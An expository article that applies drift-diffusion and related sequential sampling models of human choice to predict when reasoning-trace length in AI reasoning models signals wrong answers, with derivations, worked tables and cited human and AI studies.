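# What sequential sampling models of human choice predict about reasoning length and error in AI models

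## How sequential sampling models describe a choice

Sequential sampling models are mathematical models of choice in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. They predict how long people take to answer and how often they answer wrongly. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer also take longer over some questions than others. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer reasoning went with more errors on one set of test questions, but found no pattern on a harder set. Sequential sampling models may explain both results.

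*A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the link between time and choice with an everyday example. A friend choosing between a movie and a hike says "movie" at once. Choosing between a movie and a museum, the friend again says "movie", but after a long pause. Most people would conclude that the friend likes museums better than hiking, although the two choices alone give no reason to think so. The pause supports this conclusion because people take longer to choose when the options are closer in appeal.

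### One trial of the drift-diffusion model

The best-known sequential sampling model is the drift-diffusion model, which covers choices between two answers. Psychologists often test it with a screen of flickering dots. Some of the dots move together, either left or right, while the others move at random, and the viewer has to report the common direction. Any single glimpse is unreliable, so the viewer does better by combining many.

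In the model, one running total holds the evidence so far. It starts at zero, where neither answer has an advantage. Positive values favour the correct answer and negative values the wrong one. Over each short interval dt the total changes by

v·dt + noise

where the noise is a fresh random amount with an average of zero and a variance of s²·dt. The number v is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence moves toward the correct answer. It is high when most of the dots move together and near zero when almost none do. As Krajbich (2026) points out in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, the drift rate reflects the person as well as the question, since the same dots are harder for some viewers than for others. The decision ends when the total reaches +a, which is a correct answer, or −a, which is an error. The distance a is the boundary.

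With v = 1 and s = 1, the drift adds 0.01 to the total in each time slice of 0.01, while the noise typically moves it by about 0.1 in either direction, ten times as much. But the drift always moves the total the same way and grows in proportion to time, while the random steps partly cancel and their sum typically grows only with the square root of time. The two are typically equal in size after one unit of time, and the drift dominates after that. A single trial might climb to 0.4, fall to −0.3 and then rise to the upper boundary, giving a slow correct answer. Another trial on the same question might hit the lower boundary almost immediately, giving a fast error. Over many trials, the model's decision times have a long tail of slow decisions, as human response times do.

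What an experimenter can measure is longer than the decision itself. The viewer has to take in the screen before any evidence can build up, and has to press a key afterwards. Psychologists add this part as a separate quantity, the non-decision time:

response time = decision time + non-decision time

A person with slow fingers has long response times for reasons that have nothing to do with doubt.

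### Accuracy and mean decision time

For a fixed drift rate, boundary and noise level, two short formulas give the error rate and the average decision time. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues set them out in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006). With v for drift, a for boundary and s for noise, they are:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that passes through zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The second formula follows from the first. If P is the accuracy, the total ends at +a in a fraction P of trials and at −a in the rest, so its average final value is a(2P − 1), which equals a·tanh(va/s²) by the first formula. The total also rises by v per unit of time on average, so its average final value must equal v times the mean decision time. Dividing by v gives the second formula. When v is zero,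 this division is undefined, and the mean decision time is the limiting value, a²/s².

Accuracy and time depend only on the ratios of v, a and s, so doubling all three changes neither. Researchers therefore usually fix one of them, most often the noise. The values below are for four drift rates, with a and s both set to 1.

| Drift rate v | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
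| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |

Easier questions get faster and more accurate answers, so in a mixed set the questions that take longer also produce more errors. Among hard questions, however, average time indicates difficulty only roughly. Raising the drift from 0 to 0.5 increases accuracy by 23 percentage points but shortens the mean time by only 8%, whereas raising it from 1 to 2 increases accuracy by 10 points and shortens the mean time by more than a third.

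How long a decision takes depends on the person's caution as well as the question's difficulty. A person who wants to be careful can wait for more evidence before choosing, which the model represents as a wider boundary. With drift and noise both set to 1, a boundary of 0.5 gives 73% accuracy in a mean time of 0.23, a boundary of 1 gives 88% in 0.76, and a boundary of 2 gives 98% in 1.93. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. With zero drift and the same noise, doubling the boundary from 1 to 2 quadruples the mean time from 1 to 4, but accuracy stays at 50%.

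The same accuracy can therefore come with very different response times. A drift of 2 with a boundary of 1 gives 98% correct in 0.48 units of time, while a drift of 1 with a boundary of 2 gives the same accuracy but takes four times as long. Interpreting a long pause as a sign of doubt requires an assumption about the boundary, and people seem to take this into account. In experiments by Gates and colleagues, participants drew weaker conclusions from response times when they knew that the person choosing was careless.

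### From Wald's test to races between answers

The mathematics of these models comes from statistical work in the 1940s, when Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently worked out how to test two hypotheses without fixing the number of observations in advance. After each observation, the tester computes how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other, multiplies this ratio into a running product, and stops when the product passes an upper or lower limit. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that moves between two boundaries. As the observations become ever smaller and more frequent, the procedure approaches the drift-diffusion model. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The drift-diffusion model is therefore the fastest way to decide at a given accuracy, which is why Bogacz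 and colleagues treat it as a standard of good performance as well as a description of behaviour.

Psychologists adopted the idea in the 1960s to explain human response times. But with one fixed drift rate, correct answers and errors should have identical distributions of decision time, a pattern that experimenters rarely saw, according to Krajbich. Roger Ratcliff's 1978 model fixed this by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial, which makes errors slower on average than correct answers. Later recordings from monkeys' brains also supported the model. While the monkeys watched moving dots, activity in certain neurons that control eye movements rose at a rate proportional to the fraction of dots moving together, and it reached the same level each time just before the monkeys responded.

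A single running total has only two ends, so it can represent only two answers. Race models instead give each answer its own accumulator, which gathers evidence for that answer with its own noise. The first accumulator to reach its boundary determines the choice. David LaBerge proposed a version for two answers in 1962, and Douglas Vickers proposed another in 1970, but the design allows any number of answers.

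Races also behave differently from the drift-diffusion model when there are only two answers. If the evidence for both answers grows stronger by the same amount, the race ends sooner, but the drift-diffusion total does not change because it tracks only the difference between them. Of the six models that Bogacz and colleagues compared, the race was the only one they could not reduce to the drift-diffusion model. It is slower for a given accuracy because its stopping rule does not depend on how far ahead the leading answer is. A better rule for many answers compares the leading answer with the runner-up. That rule approaches the best possible performance as accuracy approaches 100%, but Krajbich notes that researchers have done little work on choices among many options. This gap matters here because most questions people ask language models have far more than two possible answers.

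### Reasoning models, trace length and AUROC

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in writing before answering. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to train such a model. Developers either use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to many mathematical and scientific problems, or train it to imitate the written reasoning of models already trained this way.

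The reasoning trace is the text a model produces before its final answer, and trace length is the number of tokens in that text. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) and *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) both use this definition and count tokens with each model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers differ, so 2,000 tokens from one model may not be the same amount of text as 2,000 from another, and length comparisons are safest within a single model.

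Researchers usually measure how well trace length separates wrong answers from right ones with the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer trace than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with traces of 1,500 and 4,000 tokens, and three right ones, with traces of 800, 1,200 and 2,000. The wrong answer has the longer trace in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

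The AUROC depends only on how the traces rank by length. Devic and colleagues prefer it for that reason, because a token count is not a probability and has no natural scale. Using it also helps avoid reading too much into averages. On four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), *U-Space* (2026) found that the median trace for wrong answers was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median trace for right answers. But the two distributions overlapped heavily, so many long traces ended in right answers and many short ones in errors.

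### Putting tokens in place of time

The comparison between people and reasoning models assumes that trace length corresponds to decision time, and that the point at which the model stops reasoning and answers corresponds to the boundary. It also assumes that a question's difficulty for a given model corresponds to the drift rate, with hard questions having low drift.

There is some reason to apply these models to AI reasoning. MIT News reported in 2025 that research by Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues had found a close match between the kinds of problem that took people longest and the kinds on which reasoning models used the most tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, while puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both. Seconds and tokens "measure different activities", as Wang puts it, but they can still rank problems in a similar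 order. A similar ranking does not establish that people and models share a mechanism. A long reasoning trace, like a long pause, could come from weak evidence or from a strict stopping rule, and length alone does not show which.

A question can also be difficult in more than one way. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave seven language models a task modelled on the moving dots. Letters arrived one at a time, and the model then reported which of two target letters had appeared more often. The researchers separately varied the length of the sequence, from 20 to 60 letters, and the margin between the two targets, from 5% to 20% of the target letters. The margin is the natural counterpart of drift, since a narrow margin makes the decision close. Traces got somewhat shorter as the margin widened, but they grew far more with the number of letters. In a selection of traces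 that the researchers read, the models went back over the sequence and recounted it. Much of the length came from this procedure, which makes traces long for long sequences whether the margin is wide or narrow.

The end of a model's reasoning corresponds only loosely to reaching the decision boundary, because models often go on writing after they have settled on an answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), models produced on average 760 more tokens after the last change in the answer they were heading for. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) likewise found, for every model it examined, a significant number of ineffective steps in over half of the responses. One could count these extra tokens as non-decision time. If every trace had the same number of them, the order of the traces by length would not change, but if the number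 varies, that order becomes a less reliable guide to which decisions took longer. If some kinds of question also produce more extra tokens than others, they can create a pattern in length that is unrelated to the decision.

Some AI models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which looks like a boundary that the user can adjust. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two OpenAI models at three effort levels and found that the match between trace length and human response times stayed the same. This is only weak evidence for or against treating the setting as a boundary. In the drift-diffusion model, a wider boundary lengthens decisions on every question but keeps the questions in the same order, so a match based on order should stay the same anyway.

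The two-answer formulas fail more plainly on open-ended questions. With two answers, a person who has no evidence is still right half the time. An AI model guessing at an open-ended mathematics problem is almost never right, and accuracy on very hard benchmarks falls far below 50%. The formulas can produce an accuracy of 10% only with a negative drift, about −1.1 when a and s are 1, which would mean that the evidence tends to favor the wrong answer. The mean decision time would then be 0.73, the same as for a question with 90% accuracy. Some questions do mislead AI models in this way. Others are too hard for the model but don't favor any particular wrong answer, and a race among many weakly supported answers describes those better. However, a race starts with a given list of candidate answers, while an AI model has to generate candidates as it works on an open-ended problem.

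Finally, tokens differ from clock time in two ways. A clock's ticking does not affect a person's answer, but *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens of a trace carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, so writing more of them is part of the work and can change the answer. A clock also runs at the same speed whatever a person is thinking, whereas the number of tokens a model writes depends on its training as well as on the question. The original form of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, can encourage long wrong answers because it spreads the penalty for an error over all the tokens in the response, so each token of a long wrong answer is penalized less. Devic and colleagues found that trace length still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones after they adjusted for this bias, so the bias cannot fully explain the link between length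 and error. But two models with different training may still write traces of very different lengths on a question that is equally hard for both.

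## When decision time predicts error, and when it cannot

A long reasoning trace is a sign of error only if long traces end in wrong answers more often than short ones. The drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern only for some sets of questions. In its simplest form, it predicts no link between time and error across repeated attempts at one question. For a mixed set of questions, it usually predicts slow errors, meaning wrong answers that take longer on average than right ones. For a set of misleading questions, it predicts fast errors.

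### One question with one drift rate

Suppose a person attempts the same question many times. The drift rate is v each time, the boundaries stay at +a and −a, and the running total always starts at zero. In the model, the slow answers are then exactly as accurate as the fast ones.

The proof compares how probable a path of the running total is with drift v and with no drift. A small step of size d over a short interval dt is exp(vd/s² − v²dt/(2s²)) times as probable with the drift as without it. A path is a string of such steps, so its ratio is the product of theirs. In the exponent the step sizes add up to the path's end point and the intervals add up to its duration. For paths that reach a boundary for the first time at time t, this gives the first-passage densities, which are the rates at which right and wrong answers arrive at that time:

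right answers: g(t) · exp(va/s² − v²t/(2s²))

wrong answers: g(t) · exp(−va/s² − v²t/(2s²))

Here g(t) is the rate at which a total without drift would arrive at one of the boundaries. It is the same for both, because every driftless path to the upper boundary has an equally probable mirror image that reaches the lower one at the same moment. Dividing the first line by the second cancels g(t) and every term that contains t:

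odds of a right answer at time t = exp(2va/s²)

When v, a and s all equal 1, the odds of a correct answer are about 7.4 to 1, or 88% accuracy. Accuracy is the same for the quickest and slowest answers. Right and wrong answers have the same distribution of decision times, so decision time predicts error no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

*Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) explains the result as a balance between two effects. People who answer late have seen more evidence, which tends to make late answers more accurate. But people stop early only when the first evidence happens to be strong, and this raises the accuracy of early answers. With constant boundaries the two effects cancel exactly. Any link between decision time and error must therefore come from something this set-up leaves out, such as varying drift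 rates, varying starting points or moving boundaries.

### Questions of mixed difficulty

Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, use a small example to show how differences in drift produce slow errors. High-drift decisions average 400 milliseconds and are right 95% of the time, while lower-drift decisions average 600 milliseconds and are right 80% of the time. Within each group, right and wrong answers take equally long. But when the groups are the same size, the slow group produces four fifths of the errors and fewer than half of the right answers, so errors average 560 milliseconds overall and right answers 491.

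Real questions have many drift rates, and the usual assumption is that they follow a normal distribution. Let m be its mean and η its standard deviation, which measures the drift variability. Averaging the two first-passage densities over this distribution means integrating the exponential of a quadratic in v, which has an exact solution. Apart from factors that right and wrong answers share, the result is

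exp[ (m/η² ± a/s²)² / (2(1/η² + t/s²)) ]

with the plus sign for right answers and the minus sign for wrong ones. In the ratio of the two, the squared terms cancel and only the cross term remains:

P(right | answered at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2am/(s² + η²t)))

This formula is derived without data from the standard assumptions of normally distributed drift rates, fixed boundaries and an unbiased start. Time appears only in the term η²t, so if drift rates do not vary (η = 0), accuracy is again the same at every decision time. The values below are for a = s = η = 1.

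| Mean drift m | Accuracy at t = 0.25 | Accuracy at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 17% | 34% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 54% |
| 1 | 83% | 66% |
| 2 | 96% | 79% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 93.5% |

Accuracy falls with time in the rows with positive m because late answers come mostly from questions with weak evidence. When m is 1, questions answered at t = 0.25 have an average drift of 1.33, compared with 0.44 for those answered at t = 2. The drop in accuracy is 17 percentage points when m is 1 or 2, peaks at about 19 points between those values, and is only 6 points when m is 0.25 or 4. There is thus a range of difficulty, or difficulty band, within which decision time helps predict whether an answer is right.

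Decision time can stop predicting error if m is very large, because almost every answer is then right, fast or slow. The same can happen if η is close to zero, because all the questions are then about equally hard and a slow answer is mostly due to noise. With m at 1 and η at 0.1, for example, accuracy is 88% at both times in the table.

The third, less obvious way is for the mean drift across the set to be near zero. Such a set can still contain questions with strong evidence, but the evidence favors a wrong answer as often and as strongly as it favors the right one. Fast answers come from both kinds of question, so they are wrong half the time, as slow answers are.

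When m is below zero, the pattern reverses. Most questions mislead the person answering, and the most misleading ones produce quick errors. Slow answers come from questions with weaker misleading evidence, where noise is more likely to carry the total to the correct boundary. In the table's first row, slow answers are right twice as often as fast ones. A reviewer who checked only the slowest answers in such a set would be checking the more accurate ones.

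Whether accuracy falls at a mean drift of zero also depends on what counts as right. Fudenberg and colleagues are mainly interested in choices such as which of two foods to eat, and in their model the right option is the one that the drift favours. Under that definition, with a mean drift of zero and the same values as in the table, accuracy falls from 81% at t = 0.25 to 72% at t = 2. On a benchmark with an answer key, evidence can consistently favour a wrong answer, which their definition rules out, so the table is the better guide for benchmarks.

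Even when the mean drift is zero and decision time does not predict error, it can indicate that an answer is unstable. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that slower decisions are more likely to come from weak drift in either direction, provided the boundary does not widen too quickly. A person who decides on weak evidence may well decide differently next time. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) found that people choosing between gambles, or between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one, were more likely to reverse a slow choice than a fast one when the same problem came up again.

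### Misleading questions in human experiments

The reversed pattern depends on drift rates below zero, and human experiments give it some support. Ludwig, Ahrens and Achtziger (2020), in *Errors, fast and slow*, gave 95 people probability problems that took more than 30 seconds each on average. In one problem, a description fits the stereotype of an engineer, but the person comes from a group made up mostly of lawyers, so intuition and the proportions favour different answers. In other versions of the problems, intuition and calculation led to the same answer.

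Errors were slower than right answers by 0.38 standard deviations when the two agreed and faster by 0.21 when they conflicted, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Ludwig and colleagues cite four earlier studies of mostly quicker decisions that all found slow errors under agreement and fast errors under conflict.

A simple negative drift fits the details of the conflict problems poorly. The stereotype problems misled people most, with 58% errors, yet those errors were slightly slower than the right answers. Errors were clearly faster only in problems where the mistake was to prefer, say, 19 winning envelopes out of 100 to 2 out of 10, and only 29% of answers to those were wrong. Ludwig and colleagues instead use a model with two processes, one intuitive and one deliberate, which can produce quick errors even when most people eventually get the question right.

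Memory experiments test more directly whether fast errors come from misleading evidence or from carelessness. *Do moments of inattention during study cause the error-speed effect for targets in recognition-memory tasks?* (2024) examined errors in which people said that a word they had studied was new. The faster the error, the less likely they were to choose correctly when the word appeared again in a two-choice test. This pattern fits misleading evidence, which would affect both tests, better than a careless slip, which should affect only the first. The effect did not appear when people wrongly said they had studied a word. *All types of recognition errors are (at least partly) attributable to misleading memory evidence, even false alarms* (2026) argues that misleading evidence contributes to those errors too.

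### Differences between people and between attempts

Drift rates can differ even among answers to a single question, because drift also depends on who is answering. *Distinguishing Fast and Slow Processes in Accuracy* (Coomans, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) reports data from 18,744 children who each answered the same two multiplication problems on a practice website. The children typed their answers instead of choosing between two options, and an answer counted as fast if it came within half the time limit. Based on the published counts, fast answers to 100 × 3,000 were 77% accurate and slow ones 69%. For 80 × 2, fast answers were 81% accurate and slow ones 68%.

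Some of this gap probably exists because abler children are both faster and more accurate, but differences between children do not seem to explain all of it. Coomans and colleagues tested a model in which speed and accuracy are unrelated once a child's general speed and ability are fixed, and it fitted the counts badly. A model that gave each problem one difficulty for fast answers and another for slow ones fitted almost perfectly. The children also made different kinds of mistakes in fast answers than in slow ones.

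Drift can vary even when the same person sees the same question twice, for instance because attention wanders. It therefore helps to separate within-item comparisons, which compare attempts at the same question, from across-item comparisons, which compare different questions. The η in the formula covers every source of drift variation in the data. If drift varies independently across questions and across attempts, the two variances add up to η². A within-item comparison removes the variance across questions and leaves the variance across attempts.

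Drift variability explains an uncertain share of the human pattern. Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026), in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability in the Diffusion Decision Model?*, analysed data from 132 people who judged whether they had seen words on an earlier list. For words that had been on the list, correct answers were on average 253 milliseconds faster than errors. The researchers added several measurements to the model to explain why the evidence was stronger on some trials, such as how common the word was, how recently the person had studied it, and brain recordings from the trial.

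If drift variability caused the slow errors, these measurements should have replaced most of the random spread η. They did in simulated data, where η dropped nearly to zero. In the real data, the measurements explained variation 81% as large as the original η for studied words, yet the estimate of η hardly fell. Sun and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also make errors slow. An η estimated from slow errors is therefore a poor measure of how much the questions differ in difficulty, and a better test would vary the difficulty directly.

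### Accuracy over time and the AUROC

A researcher can measure the link between time and error by how far accuracy falls as answers get slower, or by the AUROC, which measures how well time ranks wrong answers above right ones. The two measures can disagree widely when errors are rare. Suppose that on an easy test 2 of 1,000 fast answers and 20 of 1,000 slow answers are wrong. Accuracy falls by only 1.8 percentage points, from 99.8% to 98%. But if time is recorded only as fast or slow, the AUROC is 0.71, because 20 of the 22 wrong answers are slow, compared with about half of the right ones. On a harder test where 200 of 1,000 fast answers and 400 of 1,000 slow answers are wrong, accuracy falls by 20 points, but the AUROC is only 0.62.

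The formula for mixed questions behaves the same way. The values below again use a = s = η = 1, and the AUROCs come from numerical integration of the two pooled densities.

| Mean drift m | Overall accuracy | Change in accuracy from t = 0.25 to t = 2 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 22% | +17 points | 0.41 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 58% | −6 points | 0.52 |
| 1 | 78% | −17 points | 0.59 |
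| 2 | 93% | −17 points | 0.67 |
| 4 | 99.8% | −6 points | 0.73 |

As the mean m increases from 2 to 4, the fall in accuracy shrinks by almost two thirds, while the AUROC keeps rising. At much larger means, the AUROC slowly returns toward 0.5, but by then there are hardly any errors. The upper edge of the difficulty band is therefore much clearer in the fall in accuracy than in the AUROC, though the lower edge appears in both.

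The disagreement arises because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so differences near that ceiling look small. At m = 4, the odds of a correct answer fall from about 600 to 1 down to about 14 to 1, much more steeply than at m = 1, where they fall from 5 to 1 down to 2 to 1. *Fast and slow errors* (van Maanen, Katsimpokis and van Campen, 2018) recommends a form of logistic regression, which models the odds, for studying how accuracy depends on response time. The common alternative is to sort answers into time bins and average the accuracy in each. The paper shows that the result can change with the number of bins, and that ordinary significance tests on these averages can mislead.

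A high AUROC on an easy set still has limited practical use. At m = 4, 93.5% of the answers at t = 2 are right, so someone who checked them would find about one error in every 15 answers. The AUROC estimate would also be unreliable in a small sample, because at an error rate of 0.2%, a test of 500 questions would contain about one wrong answer.

### Variable starting points and fast errors

People sometimes lean toward one answer before seeing any evidence. In the model, the running total then starts closer to one boundary than the other. If the lean changes from trial to trial, errors tend to be fast, because most happen when the total starts near the wrong boundary.

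With v, a and s equal to 1, suppose the total starts at +0.5 on half the trials and at −0.5 on the rest. When it starts at −0.5, the person errs 36% of the time, and those errors take 0.42 units of time on average. When it starts at +0.5, the person errs only 3% of the time, and those errors take 0.99 units on average. Across all trials, errors take an average of 0.46 units and right answers 0.65. The question and the drift rate are the same throughout, so variable starting points can link time and error within a single item.

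Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) report in *The Diffusion Decision Model* that people's errors are typically slower than their correct answers when the task is hard or the instructions stress accuracy, and usually faster when the task is easy or the instructions stress speed. A model in which both drift and starting point vary can produce both patterns. Under time pressure people narrow their boundaries, so a given shift in starting point covers more of the distance to the boundary and has a larger effect. When the boundaries are wide, the same shift has little effect and variation in drift matters most.

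The same person's errors can be faster than their correct answers on easy problems and slower on hard ones. Ratcliff and Rouder had people judge whether patches of black and white dots were bright or dark. For one participant who had been told to be accurate, correct answers on the easiest patches took about 450 milliseconds and errors took 350 to 400. On harder patches, which this participant judged correctly 50% to 90% of the time, correct answers took 750 to 850 milliseconds and errors took 900 to 1,000. Averaging over all the patches would have hidden this reversal.

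Whether errors are slower or faster than correct answers can also differ between species. *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy Differs Between Humans and Rats* compared people and rats on the same moving-dots task. Errors were slower than correct answers in people but faster in rats, so accuracy fell with decision time in people and rose with it in rats. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making* reproduced both patterns in a drift-diffusion model by changing how much the drift rate and starting point varied. Removing both kinds of variability made the average times of correct answers and errors equal. These two kinds of variability are enough to explain the difference, but the modelling does not rule out other causes.

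### Collapsing boundaries and slow errors

A person may also become less demanding as time passes and settle for evidence that would not have been enough earlier. A collapsing boundary represents this by shrinking during the decision. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that at a fixed drift rate, with symmetric boundaries, accuracy falls with time if and only if the boundary shrinks, rises if and only if it widens, and stays constant if and only if it stays constant. The reason is that the odds formula for a single question still holds with the boundary's current height b(t) in place of a:

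odds of a right answer at time t = exp(2v·b(t)/s²)

With v and s at 1, if the boundary shrinks from 1 to 0.5, accuracy falls from 88% for the earliest answers to 73% for the latest. Like variable starting points, a collapsing boundary can link decision time to accuracy within a single question, but it makes errors slower than correct answers, while variable starting points make them faster.

For a mixed set of questions, the exponent in the earlier formula changes in the same way and becomes −2m·b(t)/(s² + η²t). Accuracy can now fall for two reasons, because late answers come from harder questions and rest on less evidence. It can fall even while the boundary widens, as long as b(t) grows more slowly than s² + η²t. Fudenberg and colleagues prove a similar result for their own definition of a right answer, in which the boundary has to grow more slowly than a square-root function of time.

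They also show that a boundary that eventually shrinks to zero is best for someone who loses the same amount with each second spent deciding and does not know how far apart the options are. The best boundary can rise before it shrinks, so accuracy on a particular choice may also rise with time. But across all the choices the person faces, accuracy never rises with time if they start with correct expectations about how far apart the options tend to be.

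To test for collapsing boundaries, Fudenberg and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 39 hungry people chose between foods they had already rated. A shrinking boundary fitted significantly better than a constant one for 36 of them. The pattern in the raw times was weaker, because only 12 people had significantly different average times for right and wrong choices, though all 12 were faster when right. The analysis also assumed that the drift on each trial equalled the difference between the two ratings. If the true drift varied around that difference, late choices would be less accurate, and the fitted boundary might appear to shrink even if it were constant.

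In a later experiment, Rahul Bhui avoided relying on ratings by showing people moving dots and paying them according to how many moved in the direction they chose. Fudenberg and colleagues report that quicker decisions were again more accurate and that a shrinking boundary fitted better than a constant one.

Researchers still disagree about how common collapsing boundaries are in people. Rasanan, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Non-decision time-informed collapsing threshold diffusion model*, cite brain recordings that suggest growing urgency during decisions, and experiments in which deadlines led people to lower their standards of evidence. They also cite studies in which a collapsing boundary fitted the data little better than a fixed one. Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015), in *Of monkeys and men*, argue that many of the studies supporting collapsing boundaries did not compare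 the competing models quantitatively.

One reason for the disagreement is that response times alone do not determine the boundary. The height of a collapsing boundary when a decision is made depends on how long the decision took, so a small error in the estimated non-decision time can produce a large error in the estimated rate of collapse. In simulations, Rasanan and colleagues recovered the boundary much more reliably when they gave the model a separate measurement of non-decision time, even a noisy one. Reasoning traces raise a similar problem, because a model may keep writing after it has settled on an answer.

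### What the models predict for reasoning traces

Ratcliff and McKoon advise using the diffusion model only for single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds, and they give reasoning tasks as an example of what to exclude. Ratcliff and Rouder suspect that much longer decisions often involve several attempts in a row. A reasoning trace can contain many steps and several attempts, so the exact percentages in the tables should not carry over to language models.

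The argument about mixed questions doesn't require the full model. It holds for any process in which harder questions take longer and produce more errors, even if time and error are unrelated within each question. The overall link between time and error can be stronger with open-ended questions, because guesses at hopeless questions almost never succeed. But if nearly every question in a set is hopeless, there are few right answers to compare with the wrong ones, and little variation in difficulty for trace length to reflect.

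With those limits in mind, the human models make the following predictions for trace length in a single language model:

1. In a set of questions of mixed difficulty, where the evidence usually favours the right answer, wrong answers should have longer traces on average and the AUROC should be above 0.5.
2. The fall in accuracy from short traces to long ones, in percentage points, should be largest on sets of medium difficulty and small on very easy and very hard sets.
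3. On easy sets, the AUROC may stay well above 0.5 even where accuracy hardly falls with length, so a flat accuracy curve there does not show that length is uninformative.
4. On sets where misleading questions are about as common and as strong as helpful ones, length should say little about error. Where misleading questions dominate, short traces should be wrong more often than long ones.
5. Restricting a set to questions of similar difficulty should weaken the link between length and error, even if overall accuracy stays the same.
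6. Across repeated attempts at one question, the AUROC should be closer to 0.5 than it is across different questions. It should be exactly 0.5 if every attempt has the same drift, an unbiased start and a constant boundary.
7. If long traces still go with errors within a single question, either the drift varies between attempts or the model accepts weaker evidence as the trace grows. If short traces go with errors instead, the model may start some attempts already leaning toward a wrong answer.
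8. A long trace should make it more likely that the model gives a different answer on another attempt, even in sets where length does not predict whether the answer is right.

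## Why very hard problems can be abandoned quickly

The predictions so far assume that a person waits for the same amount of evidence however hard the question is. But someone who can see from the start that a question is nearly hopeless has little reason to keep thinking, and may guess. Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, works out what happens when people adjust the boundary to suit each problem. Accuracy still rises steadily as problems get easier, but average time follows an inverted U, short for very easy and very hard problems and longest in between.

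### Putting a price on time

In Gonçalves's model, a person chooses between two options that are equally likely to be right. Evidence arrives as in the drift-diffusion model, with drift v and noise s. The person knows the ratio v/s, which measures how informative the evidence is, but not which option it will favour. Each unit of time reduces the person's payoff by c. In the simplest case, a right choice is worth R more than a wrong one, whichever option is right, and the person wants to maximize R times accuracy minus c times the average decision time.

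The best rule is to stop on becoming sure enough of either option. Let p be the probability of being right at that moment, and let ℓ be its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). In this simplest case, Gonçalves's stopping condition reduces to

sinh ℓ + ℓ = R·v² / (c·s²)

where sinh ℓ is the hyperbolic sine, (exp(ℓ) − exp(−ℓ))/2. The left side always rises with ℓ, so the condition has one solution. People should hold out for more certainty when a right answer is worth more, when time is cheaper, or when the evidence is more informative. The matching boundary is a = ℓs²/(2v), and the average time is

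mean decision time = ℓ · tanh(ℓ/2) · s² / (2v²)

The boundary stays constant during a decision because someone who already knows v/s learns nothing about the difficulty from how long the decision is taking. Fudenberg and colleagues assume the person does not know v/s, so their best boundary eventually collapses.

More informative evidence can make a person think for longer, because each moment of thought improves the answer more. It can also make them stop sooner, because they reach any given level of certainty faster. The first effect is stronger on very hard problems, where the person would otherwise stop almost at once. The second is stronger on easy problems, where the person is already nearly certain and has little accuracy left to gain.

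The table shows three levels of difficulty, with R, c and s all equal to 1. The last two columns show the results when the person instead uses one fixed boundary of about 0.42, the best choice for the middle problem.

| Drift rate v | Accuracy, adjusted boundary | Mean time, adjusted boundary | Accuracy, fixed boundary | Mean time, fixed boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 56% | 0.031 | 64% | 0.170 |
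| 2.27 | 87% | 0.136 | 87% | 0.136 |
| 8.9 | 99% | 0.031 | 99.9% | 0.047 |

With the fixed boundary, the person always takes longer on harder problems. On the hardest problem, they would do better to guess at once. They earn 0.64 on average from right answers, but subtracting 0.17 for time leaves 0.47, less than the 0.50 from guessing. Adjusting the boundary raises the net reward to 0.53.

The two formulas also imply that average time peaks where accuracy is about 86%, whatever the values of R and c. For two-answer choices, the model therefore predicts that as problems get harder, people start giving up sooner even on problems they still get right 80% or 70% of the time.

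Gonçalves also finds the inverted U when people value later rewards less, instead of facing a constant cost per unit of time. Gonçalves proves a looser version for choices with any number of answers, assuming that time rises with the total cost of the information people gather. When information has almost no cost, people gather nearly all of it and the total cost is low. The total is also low when information has an extremely high cost, because people gather almost none. It must be higher somewhere in between, though without further assumptions it could have more than one peak.

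### What a short time can mean

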